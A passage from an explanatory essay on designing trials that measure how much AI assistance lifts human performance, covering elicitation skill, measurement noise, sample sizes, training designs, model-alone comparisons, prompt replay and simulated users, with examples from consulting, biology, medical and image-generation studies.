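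The method requires a lot of testing, since each person has to answer enough questions both alone and with AI. Its estimates are also specific to the models and type of problem tested. Both models date from 2024, and people who were good at working around their weaknesses may have less of an advantage with newer ones. Reasoning problems also depend less than a long project would on some elicitation skills, such as choosing which files to provide.

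The choice of task matters just as much, because if a model can solve a problem from the pasted instructions, nearly everyone will get a good result and the test won't distinguish between them. Ma and colleagues chose a task where pasting the instructions didn't work. Participants had to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company, using data that didn't record who had left. When the researchers gave the agent only the instructions, it made up a label from some of the data and then predicted that label from the same data, which produced a meaningless accuracy of around 90% or more. Eleven of the 20 participants submitted work with this flaw. Participants also had to improve a flawed plan and evaluate a notebook without AI, so the researchers could observe their judgement separately from the agent's contribution. Each session took about two hours with a researcher present,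 which would be hard to arrange in a trial with hundreds of people.

### How domain skill affects every measure

All these measures also reflect some domain skill. A biologist may report being good with chatbots because she can easily tell which answers about biology are wrong. In the student trial, interaction competence correlated with scores on the earlier exam at 0.46. This is unsurprising because the exam was about machine learning and LLMs, and people who know how LLMs work have often spent a lot of time using them.

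Skill with AI is also hard to distinguish from subject knowledge in logs. The experts in the data-science study broke the problem into parts, questioned assumptions and reviewed the agent's work critically, while the novices more often copied, pasted and delegated. Anyone who saw only the logs would probably call the experts more fluent with AI, but on a legal task the experts might have behaved much like the novices. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that they did not measure what users knew about their subjects, so some of the fluency they detected may have been subject knowledge.

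The usual remedy is to measure domain skill separately, without AI, and include both measures in the analysis. The German apprentices all did a common task before the main ones, and the trial's registration, *New Technologies and Productivity*, describes it as the researchers' own measure of individual ability. Researchers can also test elicitation on a subject that none of the participants know, so that differences in knowledge matter less. But prompting skill is partly specific to a field, so a person who prompts well about an unfamiliar board game may not do so about biology. A team that can run only one test of elicitation should probably base it on the same kind of work as the trial, which means it will also need the separate measure of domain skill.

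### How a noisy measure hides a real moderator

Random error in a skill measure makes skilled and unskilled users look more alike than they are, though it doesn't bias the average uplift. Suppose 20% of the public are high-skill users who gain 20 points, the rest gain 5, and a questionnaire classifies three-quarters of each group correctly. It will label 35% of people high-skill, but more than half of them will be misclassified low-skill users. The average gain will be 11.4 points in the group labelled high-skill and 6.2 in the group labelled low-skill, so the apparent difference will be about 5 points instead of 15. Overall uplift will still be 8 points.

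A study could easily miss a difference that small. If scores are otherwise equally variable, the team would need nearly six times as many participants to detect it as with a perfect measure, on top of the larger sample that any test of a moderator requires. Previous LLM experience is an imperfect measure of skill, so this is another reason not to read much into the biology trial's result on it.

The same thing happens when researchers use a continuous score. If uplift rises steadily with skill and the errors are random, the estimated slope is, on average:

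estimated slope = true slope × reliability

A skill test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences in skill. If reliability is 0.5, uplift will appear to rise with skill half as steeply as it really does. Researchers can estimate reliability by giving people two equivalent tests, because the correlation between the scores equals the reliability of each test if their errors are independent. Averaging the two scores would raise a reliability of 0.5 to about 0.67. Dividing the estimated slope by the reliability corrects the underestimate on average, but it widens the confidence interval in the same proportion, so it can't make up for too small a sample.

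Contamination by domain skill is a bigger problem than random error because it can bias the result in either direction. If experts gain more from AI and also score higher on an AI literacy questionnaire, literacy will appear to increase uplift even if it has no effect. If experts gain less because they already do well alone, the same questionnaire may hide a real benefit of elicitation skill. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias in either case.

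## Recruiting, training and equipping participants

A team that can measure prompting skill can use the measure to decide whom to recruit or how to divide recruits between groups. It can also change participants' skill by training them or by choosing which software they use and how long they practise with it. Some of these choices affect only how precise the result is, while others change what it means.

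### Screening for experience

Screening means admitting only people above or below a certain level of skill. A team might admit only skilled users to estimate the most AI can contribute, or only unskilled users to study beginners. For *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines*, Koyuturk, Theophilou and colleagues (2025) admitted only people who had used ChatGPT at most twice. The results of a screened study apply only to people who would have passed the screen.

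Screening tends to make participants more alike, which reduces the noise in their scores. It also saves a team that is interested in one kind of user from paying for the others. But screening works poorly when the measure of skill is poor. A ceiling study that recruited with the invented questionnaire described earlier would report an uplift of 11.4 points instead of 20, and the team couldn't detect the mistake from the overall result. A short practice task with a model would probably be a safer screen, though a more expensive one.

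Recruitment can also screen people by accident. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that participants from online research platforms may be unusually comfortable with technology. According to Paskov and colleagues, researchers sometimes accept a smaller or less representative sample because hand-picked participants vary less and are more likely to finish the study. Readers can judge the consequences only if the team reports how many people it turned away, why, and how the people it kept compare with the population it wants to describe.

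Researchers need to finish screening before random assignment. If they read the chat logs afterwards and remove people in the AI group who prompted badly, they can't remove the people in the control group who would have prompted badly too, so the comparison is no longer fair.

### Stratifying the random assignment

Randomising separately within each skill level (stratifying) guards against the chance imbalances described earlier. It doesn't change what the average uplift means, because the study still includes the same people.

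In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues stratified by gender, location, job level, degree, coding skill and experience of using ChatGPT for coding. They could use this many variables because they had 986 people to assign. Even five variables with two levels each produce 32 combinations, so a trial with 110 participants would average only three or four people in each. A small trial should therefore stratify by only one or two variables, such as elicitation skill and domain skill.

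The team also has to measure skill before assignment, because people who know they will have a chatbot for the next two months may rate their own ability differently from people who know they won't. A team that measured skill before assignment but didn't stratify by it can still adjust for it in the analysis, which works nearly as well in a large trial.

A team that wants to compare skill levels can recruit the rarer level in a higher proportion than its share of the population. Suppose the team in the invented example recruits 100 high-skill and 100 low-skill users instead of 40 and 160. The simple average of the two groups' gains is 12.5 points, which doesn't represent the general public. Weighting each group's gain by its share of the public gives the correct figure of 8 points. Recruiting more high-skill users also gives the team a better estimate of their gain.

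### How many people a comparison of skill levels takes

The fourfold sample that a test of a moderator needs comes from the way that chance errors combine. Suppose a trial has N participants, half of them with AI access, and that σ is the standard deviation of their scores (a measure of how much scores vary between people). The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, is:

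standard error of the average uplift = 2σ / √N

If half of the participants are high-skill and half are low-skill, the uplift for each subgroup rests on only N/2 people, so its standard error is about 1.4 times as large. Subtracting one uplift from the other combines both errors:

standard error of the difference in uplift = 4σ / √N

The standard error of the difference in uplift between two equal-sized subgroups is twice the standard error of the average uplift. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a difference as large as the average uplift takes four times as many participants as detecting the average uplift itself. If the difference is only half as large, it takes sixteen times as many.

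With a standard deviation of 20 points, a trial needs about 200 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an average uplift of 8 points at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about 800 to detect an 8-point difference in uplift between two subgroups of equal size, and about 3,200 to detect a 4-point difference. The guidelines recommend a stricter threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI, which raises these figures to about 330, 1,330 and 5,330. Only three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had more than 1,000 participants.

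The invented example is an easier case, because high-skill users gain 15 points more than low-skill users. At the 5% level, the trial would need about 225 participants if half were high-skill, and about 350 if only a fifth were high-skill, as in the general public. All these figures assume a perfect measure of skill, so a real trial would need more. A team that can't recruit that many people can still report uplift by skill level, but it should say in advance that the comparison is exploratory.

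### Training everyone before assignment

Researchers can also raise participants' skill by training them. If they train everyone before assigning groups, as in the 2025 biology trial, the difference between the groups measures the effect of AI access alone, among people with that training. Anyone who quits because the course is tedious leaves before assignment, so these departures can't make the groups unequal.

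Training every participant is suitable for estimating the most that AI can contribute, or for a study for an employer that plans to train its staff, but not for a study of typical users. It also tends to make participants more alike in skill, which makes it harder to measure how uplift varies with skill.

The control group may also react badly, because the researchers tell these participants not to use a chatbot just after they have learned what one could do for them. According to the guidelines, they may become discouraged and make less effort, which inflates the measured uplift, or they may work harder to prove that they can manage without AI, which reduces it. Some may cheat by using a chatbot anyway. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that he expected cheating to be a bigger problem than in a drug trial, where the control group usually can't get the drug.

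A team that describes its participants as trained should check that the training worked, for instance by giving them a practice task before and after the course. If their scores don't improve, the uplift may be about the same as untrained users would get.

### Training only the AI group

If only the AI group receives training, the study measures the combined effect of AI access and training. Wiles and colleagues ran a trial close to this design in March and April 2024. They randomly assigned consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) to two groups. One group got GPT-4 and 15 to 20 minutes of training in prompting it about technical problems. The other got the same amount of training in using Google, the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and other public resources. Each participant then had 90 minutes for each of two data-science tasks, from a set of three covering coding, statistics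 and prediction. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would get them wrong without human help.

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, a later version of the paper, Wiles and colleagues report that the AI group scored 49, 20 and 17 percentage points higher than the control group on the coding, statistics and prediction tasks. The control group also had a lesson, so the AI group's advantage can't have come just from receiving some training. But it could have come from ChatGPT, the prompting lesson or both together, and the study can't separate these effects. Consultants who had ChatGPT without the lesson might have done almost as well, or much worse.

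For this reason, the guidelines advise against combining AI access with extra training. That is good advice for a study of the effect of access alone, but an employer that plans to introduce ChatGPT with a short course wants to know the combined effect. It would be a mistake to report the 49 points as the effect of ChatGPT alone.

The same problem affects another of the study's findings. After the tasks, the researchers asked both groups how likely GPT-4 was to solve various problems. For each of the four problems that GPT-4 couldn't solve, the AI group rated its chances 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the control group did. The training may have exaggerated the model's abilities, or participants may have become overconfident by using it.

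Dropout was another weakness. Of the 986 people assigned, 573 began the experiment and 487 completed both tasks, so the main analysis omits about half of those assigned. Among those who began, 87% of the AI group and 83% of the control group finished, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, the AI group was significantly more likely to submit the coding task. Wiles and colleagues calculated how far unequal dropout could have shifted their main results, and all of those results remained significant.

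### The two-by-two design

To separate the effect of access from the effect of training, researchers can randomly assign participants to four groups: neither, AI access only, training only, or both. Suppose a prompting course would raise the share of high-skill users among the general public from 20% to 80%, and so raise the average uplift from 8 points to 17, as in the earlier example. Suppose too that the course raises scores by 2 points even without AI, because it teaches people to break a problem into parts. The average scores might be:

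| | No AI access | AI access | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No course | 50 | 58 | 8 |
| Course | 52 | 69 | 17 |
| Effect of the course | 2 | 11 | 9 |

The first two rows give the uplift for untrained and trained people. The bottom row gives the effect of the course without AI, its effect with AI, and the difference between the two, which statisticians call the interaction. Here it means that AI access adds 9 points more for people who have taken the course. A study that compared only the group with both and the group with neither would find a difference of 19 points:

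69 − 50 = 8 (AI access alone) + 2 (course alone) + 9 (interaction)

Randomly assigning participants to a course in prompting can also help show whether skill itself makes a difference. If people who are already skilled at prompting gain more from AI, the cause may be their curiosity or subject knowledge. Random assignment removes this problem, but the result still applies to one particular course, which might work by making people enthusiastic about AI or persuading them to use it more often. An hour's teaching may also have different effects from a year's practice.

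The interaction is a difference between two uplifts, so the earlier arithmetic applies to it too. With a standard deviation of 20 points and four groups of equal size, detecting an interaction of 9 points would take about 620 participants. A team that needs only the uplift for trained people can run just the second row of the table, which means training everyone. A team could instead leave out the group that takes the course but has no AI. It would still learn how much the course helps AI users, but it couldn't calculate the 17-point uplift for trained people without knowing that they would score 52 without AI. This matters little if the course teaches nothing that is useful without a chatbot.

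### Experiments that tested training

In 2023, researchers ran an experiment with three of these four groups at BCG, the firm that Wiles and colleagues later studied. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports that 758 consultants worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of prompt engineering in videos and documents. No group received the overview without GPT-4. Of the consultants, 385 developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 short tasks that suited GPT-4. The other 373 analysed a business case that GPT-4 tended to get wrong.

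On the shoe tasks, human graders gave the control group an average of 4.38 out of 10 for quality, the group with GPT-4 alone 5.68, and the group that also had the overview 5.86. Access to GPT-4 therefore added 1.30 points, and the overview added another 0.18. The p-value for the difference between the two AI groups ranged from 0.014 to 0.049, depending on the analysis, so the difference would not meet the guidelines' stricter threshold. The overview made no significant difference to how many tasks people completed or how fast they worked.

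The business case was designed so that the spreadsheet looked complete but the right answer depended on details in the interview notes. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion even when it had all the material. In the control group, 84.5% of participants recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who also had the overview. The 95% interval for the gap between the two AI groups, roughly calculated from the group sizes, is about −1 to 22 percentage points, so the overview may have done considerable harm or none.

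The groups ranked in the opposite order when graders rated the coherence of their recommendations: 7.33 with the overview, 6.90 with GPT-4 alone and 5.86 without AI. People with the overview also finished nearly five minutes sooner on average than those with GPT-4 alone. The overview may have helped people get polished answers and made them more willing to accept them. The experiment can't confirm this, and it used an April 2023 version of GPT-4 on a task the researchers chose because the model struggled with it. Newer models would probably fail on different tasks. Still, a team that trains participants to prompt should also teach them to check the output, and should include at least one task on which the model's obvious answer is wrong.

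Koyuturk and colleagues compared three sets of prompting guidelines, which came from their own earlier work, a published catalogue of prompt patterns, and ChatGPT itself. Their 107 participants first tried three times to get ChatGPT to act as a personal teacher and explain the dangers of social media. The researchers then trained each participant on one randomly assigned set of guidelines, and participants tried the same task three more times. Their prompts (p = 0.005) and the resulting conversations (p = 0.002) improved after training, but the improvement didn't differ significantly between the three sets.

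The study does not establish that any reasonable advice helps, because every participant received some training. A group that practised without guidelines would have made the study much more informative, by showing how much participants improve just from trying the same task six times. The three groups had only 20, 57 and 30 members, and their guidelines partly overlapped, so the study could easily have missed a real difference between the groups. GPT-4o also did most of the scoring, and its accuracy averaged only 73% when the researchers compared it with expert judgements.

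### Choosing the interface, tools and practice time

Some equipment, such as a prompting checklist, does part of the user's work. *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared bare requests, such as "Plan a vacation in Europe", with versions rewritten from a checklist that covered the model's role, the context and the format of the answer. Outputs averaged 5.67 out of 8 for the bare requests and 7.50 for the rewritten ones. This is weak evidence because the study was very small and the people who ran the prompts also scored the outputs. It also had no outside participants, so it can't show whether ordinary users would follow such a checklist. If they did, a trial that built one into its interface would probably find more uplift among beginners, but the result would apply only to people who had the checklist.

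When researchers choose the model, connect it to the right files or write background instructions for participants, they remove some of the skill the task would otherwise require. This helps in estimating the most that AI can contribute. To estimate what typical users gain, it is better to provide the ordinary product with its default settings. The 2023 BCG experiment used a custom platform that let the researchers record every prompt. The platform resembled ChatGPT and kept the default settings, so it was not much better or worse than the public tool.

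The interface can also differ between the two groups in ways unrelated to AI. If the AI group's software also organises notes or breaks the task into steps, the trial measures the effect of those features as well. The guidelines recommend giving the control group the same interface with the AI features switched off. This comparison isolates the effect of the AI, but a company deciding whether to buy the whole product may prefer to compare it with the software its staff use now.

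Researchers also need to keep the AI model from changing during a study. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that while his team was designing a cybersecurity study, an update made the publicly available model refuse more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available to them. If an update reaches all participants at the same time, the comparison between groups can still be fair, but it measures the effect of a changing system. If some participants have used the old version and others the new one, it is unclear what the AI group had access to. Using the same version throughout the study avoids both problems, though this may require the developer's cooperation.

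The control group's equipment needs as much care. Researchers told Paskov and colleagues about lending participants restricted laptops, blocking AI websites on the network and offering an "amnesty" after the study, so people could admit using AI without penalty. A study team can then check how the result changes without those people. The main analysis should normally still include everyone, because the people who cheat may be the ones who found the task hardest.

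The less participants practise beforehand, the more of the measured task they spend learning to use the tool. In a 90-minute task, someone who spends the first 20 minutes learning where to upload a file loses almost a quarter of the time. A practice session before assignment removes most of this loss. It also reduces the excitement of using a new tool, which can temporarily raise effort. But it doesn't turn a beginner into an expert. In the student trial described earlier, an extra hour a day with ChatGPT brought no clear gain.

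In a study that lasts for weeks, the AI group keeps learning to use the model while researchers measure the group's performance. An average over the whole period therefore mixes the uplift for beginners with the uplift for people who have had weeks of practice. Weekly results can show whether uplift is still rising when the study ends. If it is, the final weeks give a better estimate of what practised users gain than the overall average does, though that estimate may still be too low.

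## Separating what the user adds from what the model adds

The uplift a team measures depends on both the users and the model, however carefully the team recruits and trains its participants. An uplift of 8 points could mean either that the model had little more to offer or that the participants failed to get more from it. Researchers can investigate this by comparing assisted participants with the model alone, or by running the participants' prompts on a different model.

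### The share of the available gain

Suppose the general public in the invented example average 50 points without AI and 58 with it, and the model alone scores 70. Participants could have gained 20 points by handing in the model's answers unchanged. They gained 8, or 40% of what was available. The general formula is:

share of available gain realised = (assisted score − control score) / (model-alone score − control score)

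A share of 0 means assisted participants scored the same as the control group, and a share of 1 means they scored the same as the model alone. The share is negative if AI access lowered their scores, and above 1 if they beat the model. If both kinds of user in the example would score 50 without AI, low-skill users realise a quarter of the available gain and high-skill users all of it.

The formula makes sense only when the model alone clearly outscores the control group. On the BCG business case described earlier, GPT-4 alone scored roughly zero, the control group scored 84.5%, and the consultants who had GPT-4 but no overview scored 70.6%. The formula gives −13.9 / −84.5, or 0.16, which is a positive share even though the consultants with GPT-4 did worse than the control group. When the model and the control group score about the same, the denominator is close to zero, and a small error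 in either score can change the share greatly. Researchers should therefore publish all three scores and not just the share.

Some tasks have no model-alone score. A chatbot can't do bench work, so nobody can calculate the share for the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. At most, researchers could score the models' written advice, but giving advice is a different task from doing the bench work.

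### Novices and models on the same biology questions

For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) collected the scores that the formula needs. They gave difficult computer-based problems from eight question sets to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. The control group could search the internet but not use LLMs. The AI group could also use several models from the first half of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from partway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

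Novices with LLMs had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly compared with those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87). This headline result is reported as 4.16 times more accurate, but adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or about three and a half times. That is still a large effect, though most answers were wrong even with AI.

The study had two groups of participants. Forty-seven people with technical backgrounds and some programming experience did the coding and longer problems, usually one each. Only ten people, most with degrees in subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered the multiple-choice and written questions, which they worked on over two months. These ten alternated between working with and without LLMs from one question to the next. Comparing each person's results with and without LLMs removes the effect of differences in ability between people, but the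 order wasn't random, and something learned from an LLM on one question could have helped on the next. Scale AI, which ran the study with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, notes that some participants had experience of prompt engineering and of evaluating LLMs. Although these participants were novices in biology, they may not have been novices at prompting LLMs.

One of the ten-person group's tests was the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, on which participants had to select every correct statement from a list. They scored 0.104 without LLMs and 0.413 with them, and the models alone averaged 0.411:

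(0.413 − 0.104) / (0.411 − 0.104) = 0.309 / 0.307 ≈ 1.0

These users got about as much from the models as they would have by copying the answers of an average one. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the same ten people scored only 0.253 with LLMs, while the model-alone score was 0.492. Zhang and colleagues plot the control score for this test but don't state it in the text. The formula still sets a limit, because the share is largest when the control score is zero:

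(0.253 − 0) / (0.492 − 0) ≈ 0.51

A control score of 0.10 would reduce the share of the available gain that participants realised to 0.39, and a control score of 0.20 would reduce it to 0.18. So participants realised at most about half of the available gain on this test.

These results don't show that the participants were twice as good at using LLMs for questions about pathogens. The 0.411 is an average across models, whereas 0.492 appears to be the best model's score. If the best model had scored 0.50 on the pathogen test, the share for that test would have been 0.78 instead of 1.0. The samples were also small. The pathogen test had 40 questions, with two participants assigned to each. Even if that means 80 independent answers in the AI group, the 95% interval for the share runs from roughly 0.65 to 1.35, without counting any error in the models' scores.

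Comparing participants with the average model shows how they did relative to someone who chose a model at random and copied its answers. The best model is a harder standard, because matching it also requires knowing which model to use. Participants in this study evidently disagreed about which to use, since even the most popular model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received only a third of all messages. A team that reports a share should say which comparison it used and use it throughout.

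### The same calculation for medical advice

The medical trial by Bean and colleagues (preprint 2025, *Nature Medicine* 2026) gives a much lower share of the available gain. On their own, the three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had higher odds of success than the models' users, which implies that it succeeded in somewhat under half of cases and that the share was about −0.3.

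Participants also had to choose a course of action, such as calling an ambulance or looking after themselves at home. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases, and their users in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. The share was therefore close to zero, but much less gain was available. The same people and models can thus produce quite different shares, depending on which outcome the researchers score.

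Bean and colleagues also recorded whether a relevant condition had come up at any point in each conversation, which makes it possible to split the gap:

model alone − final answer = (model alone − came up in conversation) + (came up in conversation − final answer)

A relevant condition came up in roughly 66 to 73% of conversations, 22 to 29 percentage points less often than when the scenario was pasted in directly. At least another 31 points were lost between the conversation and the final answer, so better questions alone would have recovered less than half of the loss. The split is approximate because some participants may have written down a correct condition they had thought of themselves.

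### What a gap can mean

Participants may do worse than the model alone because they ask it poor questions, as in the medical trial, but they may also get the right answer and reject it.

Zhang and colleagues found some signs of this. They used an LLM to classify what participants wrote about their work. By that classification, 83.1% of those with LLMs had tried to verify an output at least once, and 51.9% were unsure which model to believe when answers differed. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score better. This doesn't establish that deference helped, because people may defer more on questions that are easy for the models. But distrust alone could explain the result in molecular biology. A participant who rejected half of the best model's answers at random, and replaced them all with wrong ones, would score about 0.25, almost exactly the group's score.

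Distrust was also not unreasonable, since the model was wrong about half the time, but participants had trouble telling when to distrust it, even when they felt sure. Across the study, assisted participants who said they were 100% confident scored only about 0.45 on average. Advising people to accept all of the model's answers would have raised scores on this test but lowered them on the BCG business case.

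A single wrong judgement makes the whole answer count as wrong, so someone who accepts five of a model's six correct judgements and overrules the sixth is marked wrong. Zhang and colleagues also calculated how many changes each answer needed to become correct, which distinguishes near misses from worse answers. Participants did better with LLMs than without on that measure too.

A gap can also arise when people and models do different tasks. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers gave each model the question in a single prompt, using a standard format that required a set of options. Participants had up to 90 minutes, could use several models and the web, and had to submit a best guess every half hour. The novices outscored human experts on three of four tests, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so extra time may explain part of the novices' advantage.

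The differences were greater on one long virology problem. Participants received a research paper describing the system, while the models had to find suitable literature themselves. The participants' version of one part accidentally left out an instruction that accounted for three of the ten marking criteria, so the researchers marked people on the other seven. Two of the four models refused most or all of the requests, and each refusal counted as zero. Participants scored 0.534 with LLMs and 0.582 without, which was not a statistically significant difference. Any share calculated from these scores would reflect the refusals and the missing instruction at least as much as anything the users did.

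A trial can separate poor questions from distrust by adding a third group, which receives the model's answer to each question instead of a chatbot. Suppose this group scored 64 in the invented example, where the control group scored 50, chatbot users 58 and the model alone 70. The third group would have lost 6 points by rejecting or misreading the model's answers. The other 6 points of the 12-point gap between chatbot users and the model would come from having to get the answer through conversation. This split is approximate too, because people may trust an answer more after working for it. But participants would be assigned to the groups at random, unlike in a comparison of trusting and distrustful participants.

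### Why the model-alone score is not a ceiling

A person using the model can do better than the model alone, although the term "available gain" suggests otherwise. The person may know something the model doesn't, catch a mistake or combine the best parts of several answers. The model-alone score also depends on how well the researchers prompted the model. A single prompt is usually a modest attempt to get the model's best work, and the same model might score higher with web access, more attempts or better instructions. A better prompt from the researchers would lower the participants' share even if the participants did nothing differently.

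Zhang and colleagues report one case in which users beat the best model. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic problems, assisted participants scored 0.278, compared with 0.211 for the best model alone and 0.107 for the average model alone. If the control group scored below the best model, the share against that model is at least 1.3. The researchers suggest that working back and forth with an LLM is especially valuable on less structured problems.

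That is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The study used only 18 of these questions, with one participant assigned to each, so 0.278 is five correct answers and 0.211 is about four. The researchers also stopped collecting data on this test early because a few participants had found the questions posted in full online. One lucky guess or one answer found online would account for the difference.

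Still, one convincing case would be enough to rule out treating the model-alone score as an upper limit in general. A developer that needs a ceiling estimate for a release decision should take the higher of the model-alone score and the score of its most skilled participants, and should make a serious attempt to raise both. A high model-alone score with little measured uplift calls for particular caution, because it suggests that users could gain a lot just by learning to prompt well and to trust the model's correct answers.

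### Replaying prompts on another model

Replaying means running prompts that people wrote for one model on another model. Since the prompts stay the same, any change in the results comes from the model. When two groups' prompts are run on the same model, any difference in the results comes from the prompts.

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) used this method to study what happens when people get a better model. In December 2023 they asked people recruited online to copy a picture as closely as possible by describing it to an image generator. Each participant had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts, and the best fifth earned a bonus worth twice the basic payment. The analysis covers 1,893 people, randomly assigned to DALL-E 2, its more capable successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that rewrote their prompts.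 Participants didn't know which model they had. No group worked without AI, so the study measures the gain from a better model and not uplift.

The researchers scored each prompt by generating ten images from it and using software to measure their similarity to the target. DALL-E 3 users scored 0.0164 higher on average than DALL-E 2 users, a fairly small difference (0.19 standard deviations). The DALL-E 3 users also wrote 24% longer prompts and more often built on their previous attempt. Because the researchers assigned the models at random, the model caused these differences in behaviour.

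The researchers then ran each group's prompts on the other group's model. They did this several weeks later, so they also ran the original combinations again in case the models had changed in the meantime. The results, in thousandths of a point above DALL-E 2 users' own scores, were:

| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | 8.4 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | 2.0 | 16.4 |

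Jahani and colleagues split the total gain as follows, where Q is the average quality of the images:

model effect = Q(new model, old prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts)

prompting effect = Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(new model, old prompts)

The model effect was 8.4 thousandths, or 51% of the gain, and the prompting effect was 7.9 thousandths, or 48%. The two don't add up exactly to the total because the researchers estimated each effect separately. A team that had run its old participants' prompts on DALL-E 3 would have found only about half of the improvement that users of the new model achieved. Results can therefore change between two dates partly because users prompt differently.

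The split depends on the order of the steps, though. If the new prompts come first, they add only 2.0 thousandths on DALL-E 2, which could easily be chance (p = 0.56), and the switch to DALL-E 3 then adds 14.4. In this order, prompting accounts for 12% of the gain and the model for 88%. Both calculations are valid. They differ because prompts and model interact, as in the two-by-two design described earlier. The interaction here is about 6 thousandths, because the longer prompts helped only on a model that could follow them. The researchers' order suits an organisation that upgrades its model and then waits for its staff to adapt, but "half of the gain came from prompting" applies only to that sequence. The prompting effect in that sequence (p = 0.024) would not meet the stricter 0.5% threshold for new claims either.

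The result also changes with the task. In mid-2025, Jahani and colleagues asked another 1,857 people to design logos for imaginary organisations, using the same three versions of the image generator. DALL-E 3 users did 0.57 standard deviations better, and the model effect accounted for 92.7% of the improvement. The prompting effect accounted for 7.2% and was not statistically significant, although DALL-E 3 users again wrote prompts about 25% longer. The researchers argue that adapting a prompt matters more when the task has a definite target.

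That explanation seems reasonable, but the experiments differed in other ways. They took place 18 months apart, so the later participants may have started with more practice using AI. The scoring also differed. An LLM compared pairs of logos and chose the better one nearly 21 million times. People who judged a sample of the pairs often disagreed badly with one another, so it is unclear whether any scoring method could have detected a modest improvement from better prompts.

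The prompting effect measures how a group of users changed its prompts in response to a better model. Both groups had the same mix of skilled and unskilled people, so the effect does not measure how much elicitation skill matters overall. To study differences in skill, researchers could replay skilled and unskilled participants' prompts on a single model. Replay could also help explain why the two invented teams found uplifts of 8 and 14 points with different models. If the second team's prompts still produced much better work than the first's on the same model, at least part of the gap would come from the users.

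### When software rewrites the prompt

GPT-4 normally expands or rephrases each DALL-E 3 prompt before the image generator receives it, and users don't see the rewriting. Jahani and colleagues left it on for one group in each experiment. For the main DALL-E 3 group, they suppressed most of it with a hidden instruction.

Rewriting removed 58% of the benefit of DALL-E 3 when people were copying a picture (interval 40% to 76%). It often added details that were not in the target or changed wording that users had chosen carefully. Extra detail does less damage when there is no single correct image. In the logo task, rewriting was associated with a 3.2% increase in measured quality (interval −5.6% to 12.1%), but it may have made no difference.

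An automatic prompt improver therefore can't fully replace a skilled user. It may help people who leave out things that any good prompt would contain, but it can't determine which of several goals the user has in mind. Hidden rewriting also makes skill harder to measure, because two people who type very different requests may send the model similar ones. A research team should find out whether the product rewrites prompts and, if possible, record both what participants typed and what the model received. Otherwise, a replay meant to compare two models may compare two rewriting systems instead.

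### Conversations and simulated users

Replay worked for Jahani and colleagues partly because their image generators had no memory, so every prompt had to be complete in itself. The researchers told participants this. In most work with a chatbot, however, each message after the first depends on the reply before it.

Suppose a patient tells a chatbot about a headache, the chatbot asks how the pain began, and the patient answers "very suddenly". A researcher then replays the patient's messages on a second chatbot, which asks whether painkillers have helped. "Very suddenly" doesn't answer that question. The patient would have written something else, but there is no record of what. The recorded messages are likely to drift further from what the user would have said as the conversation goes on.

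The researcher could avoid the mismatch by keeping the first chatbot's replies in the transcript and having the second chatbot write only the next reply. That would show how the second chatbot continues a conversation the first had steered, possibly in the wrong direction, but not where the patient would have ended up after talking to the second chatbot from the beginning.

Opening messages are safer to replay because they don't depend on the model's replies. Running the incomplete opening messages from the medical trial on a newer model would show how often its replies include questions about the missing symptoms. That would be useful even without knowing how the patients would have answered. Researchers can also study transcripts without replaying them, as a later reanalysis of the laboratory trial's transcripts did.

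Even with single prompts, replay can measure how good people's requests were but not whether they would have recognised the best output, which is also part of elicitation skill. Jahani and colleagues scored the images from every prompt, so participants' ability to choose among them didn't affect the main results. In the medical trial, more of the loss came after the model had mentioned a correct condition than before, and a replay would have missed all of that later loss.

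Researchers try to fill these gaps with simulated users. They give a second LLM a description of the situation and tell it to act as the user. The simulated user can respond to whatever the tested model writes, ask follow-up questions and give a final answer, so the conversation stays coherent with any model. Thousands of simulated conversations cost much less than a trial with a few hundred people.

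Bean and colleagues also tested simulated patients in place of real participants. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in around 60% of cases, far more often than the real participants, and their results did not predict the failures that occurred with people. A developer that relied on the simulation would have expected its chatbot to do better than the control group's usual sources, but it did worse. Running more simulated conversations wouldn't have helped, because the error came from how the simulated patients behaved, not chance.

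Several things could explain the difference. An LLM playing a patient tends to write clearly, pass on the details it was given and recognise disease names. It also continues the conversation when a person might lose interest or stop after one reply. Researchers can tell it to be vague or forgetful, but it will then make the mistakes they thought of, which may not be the ones that people make.

A team that wants to use simulated users should first test them on a model and task for which it already has results from people. The simulated users should match people's average score and get the same questions wrong, because errors can cancel out in an average. If they do, the team can use them with more confidence on a similar model, though people may behave differently with a model that asks more questions or sounds more certain. Simulated users are easier to justify for finding confusing instructions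 before a trial or comparing how two models handle incomplete information, but researchers who need to measure the uplift for typical users still have to recruit real people.

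## Explaining a null result: the 2025 laboratory trial

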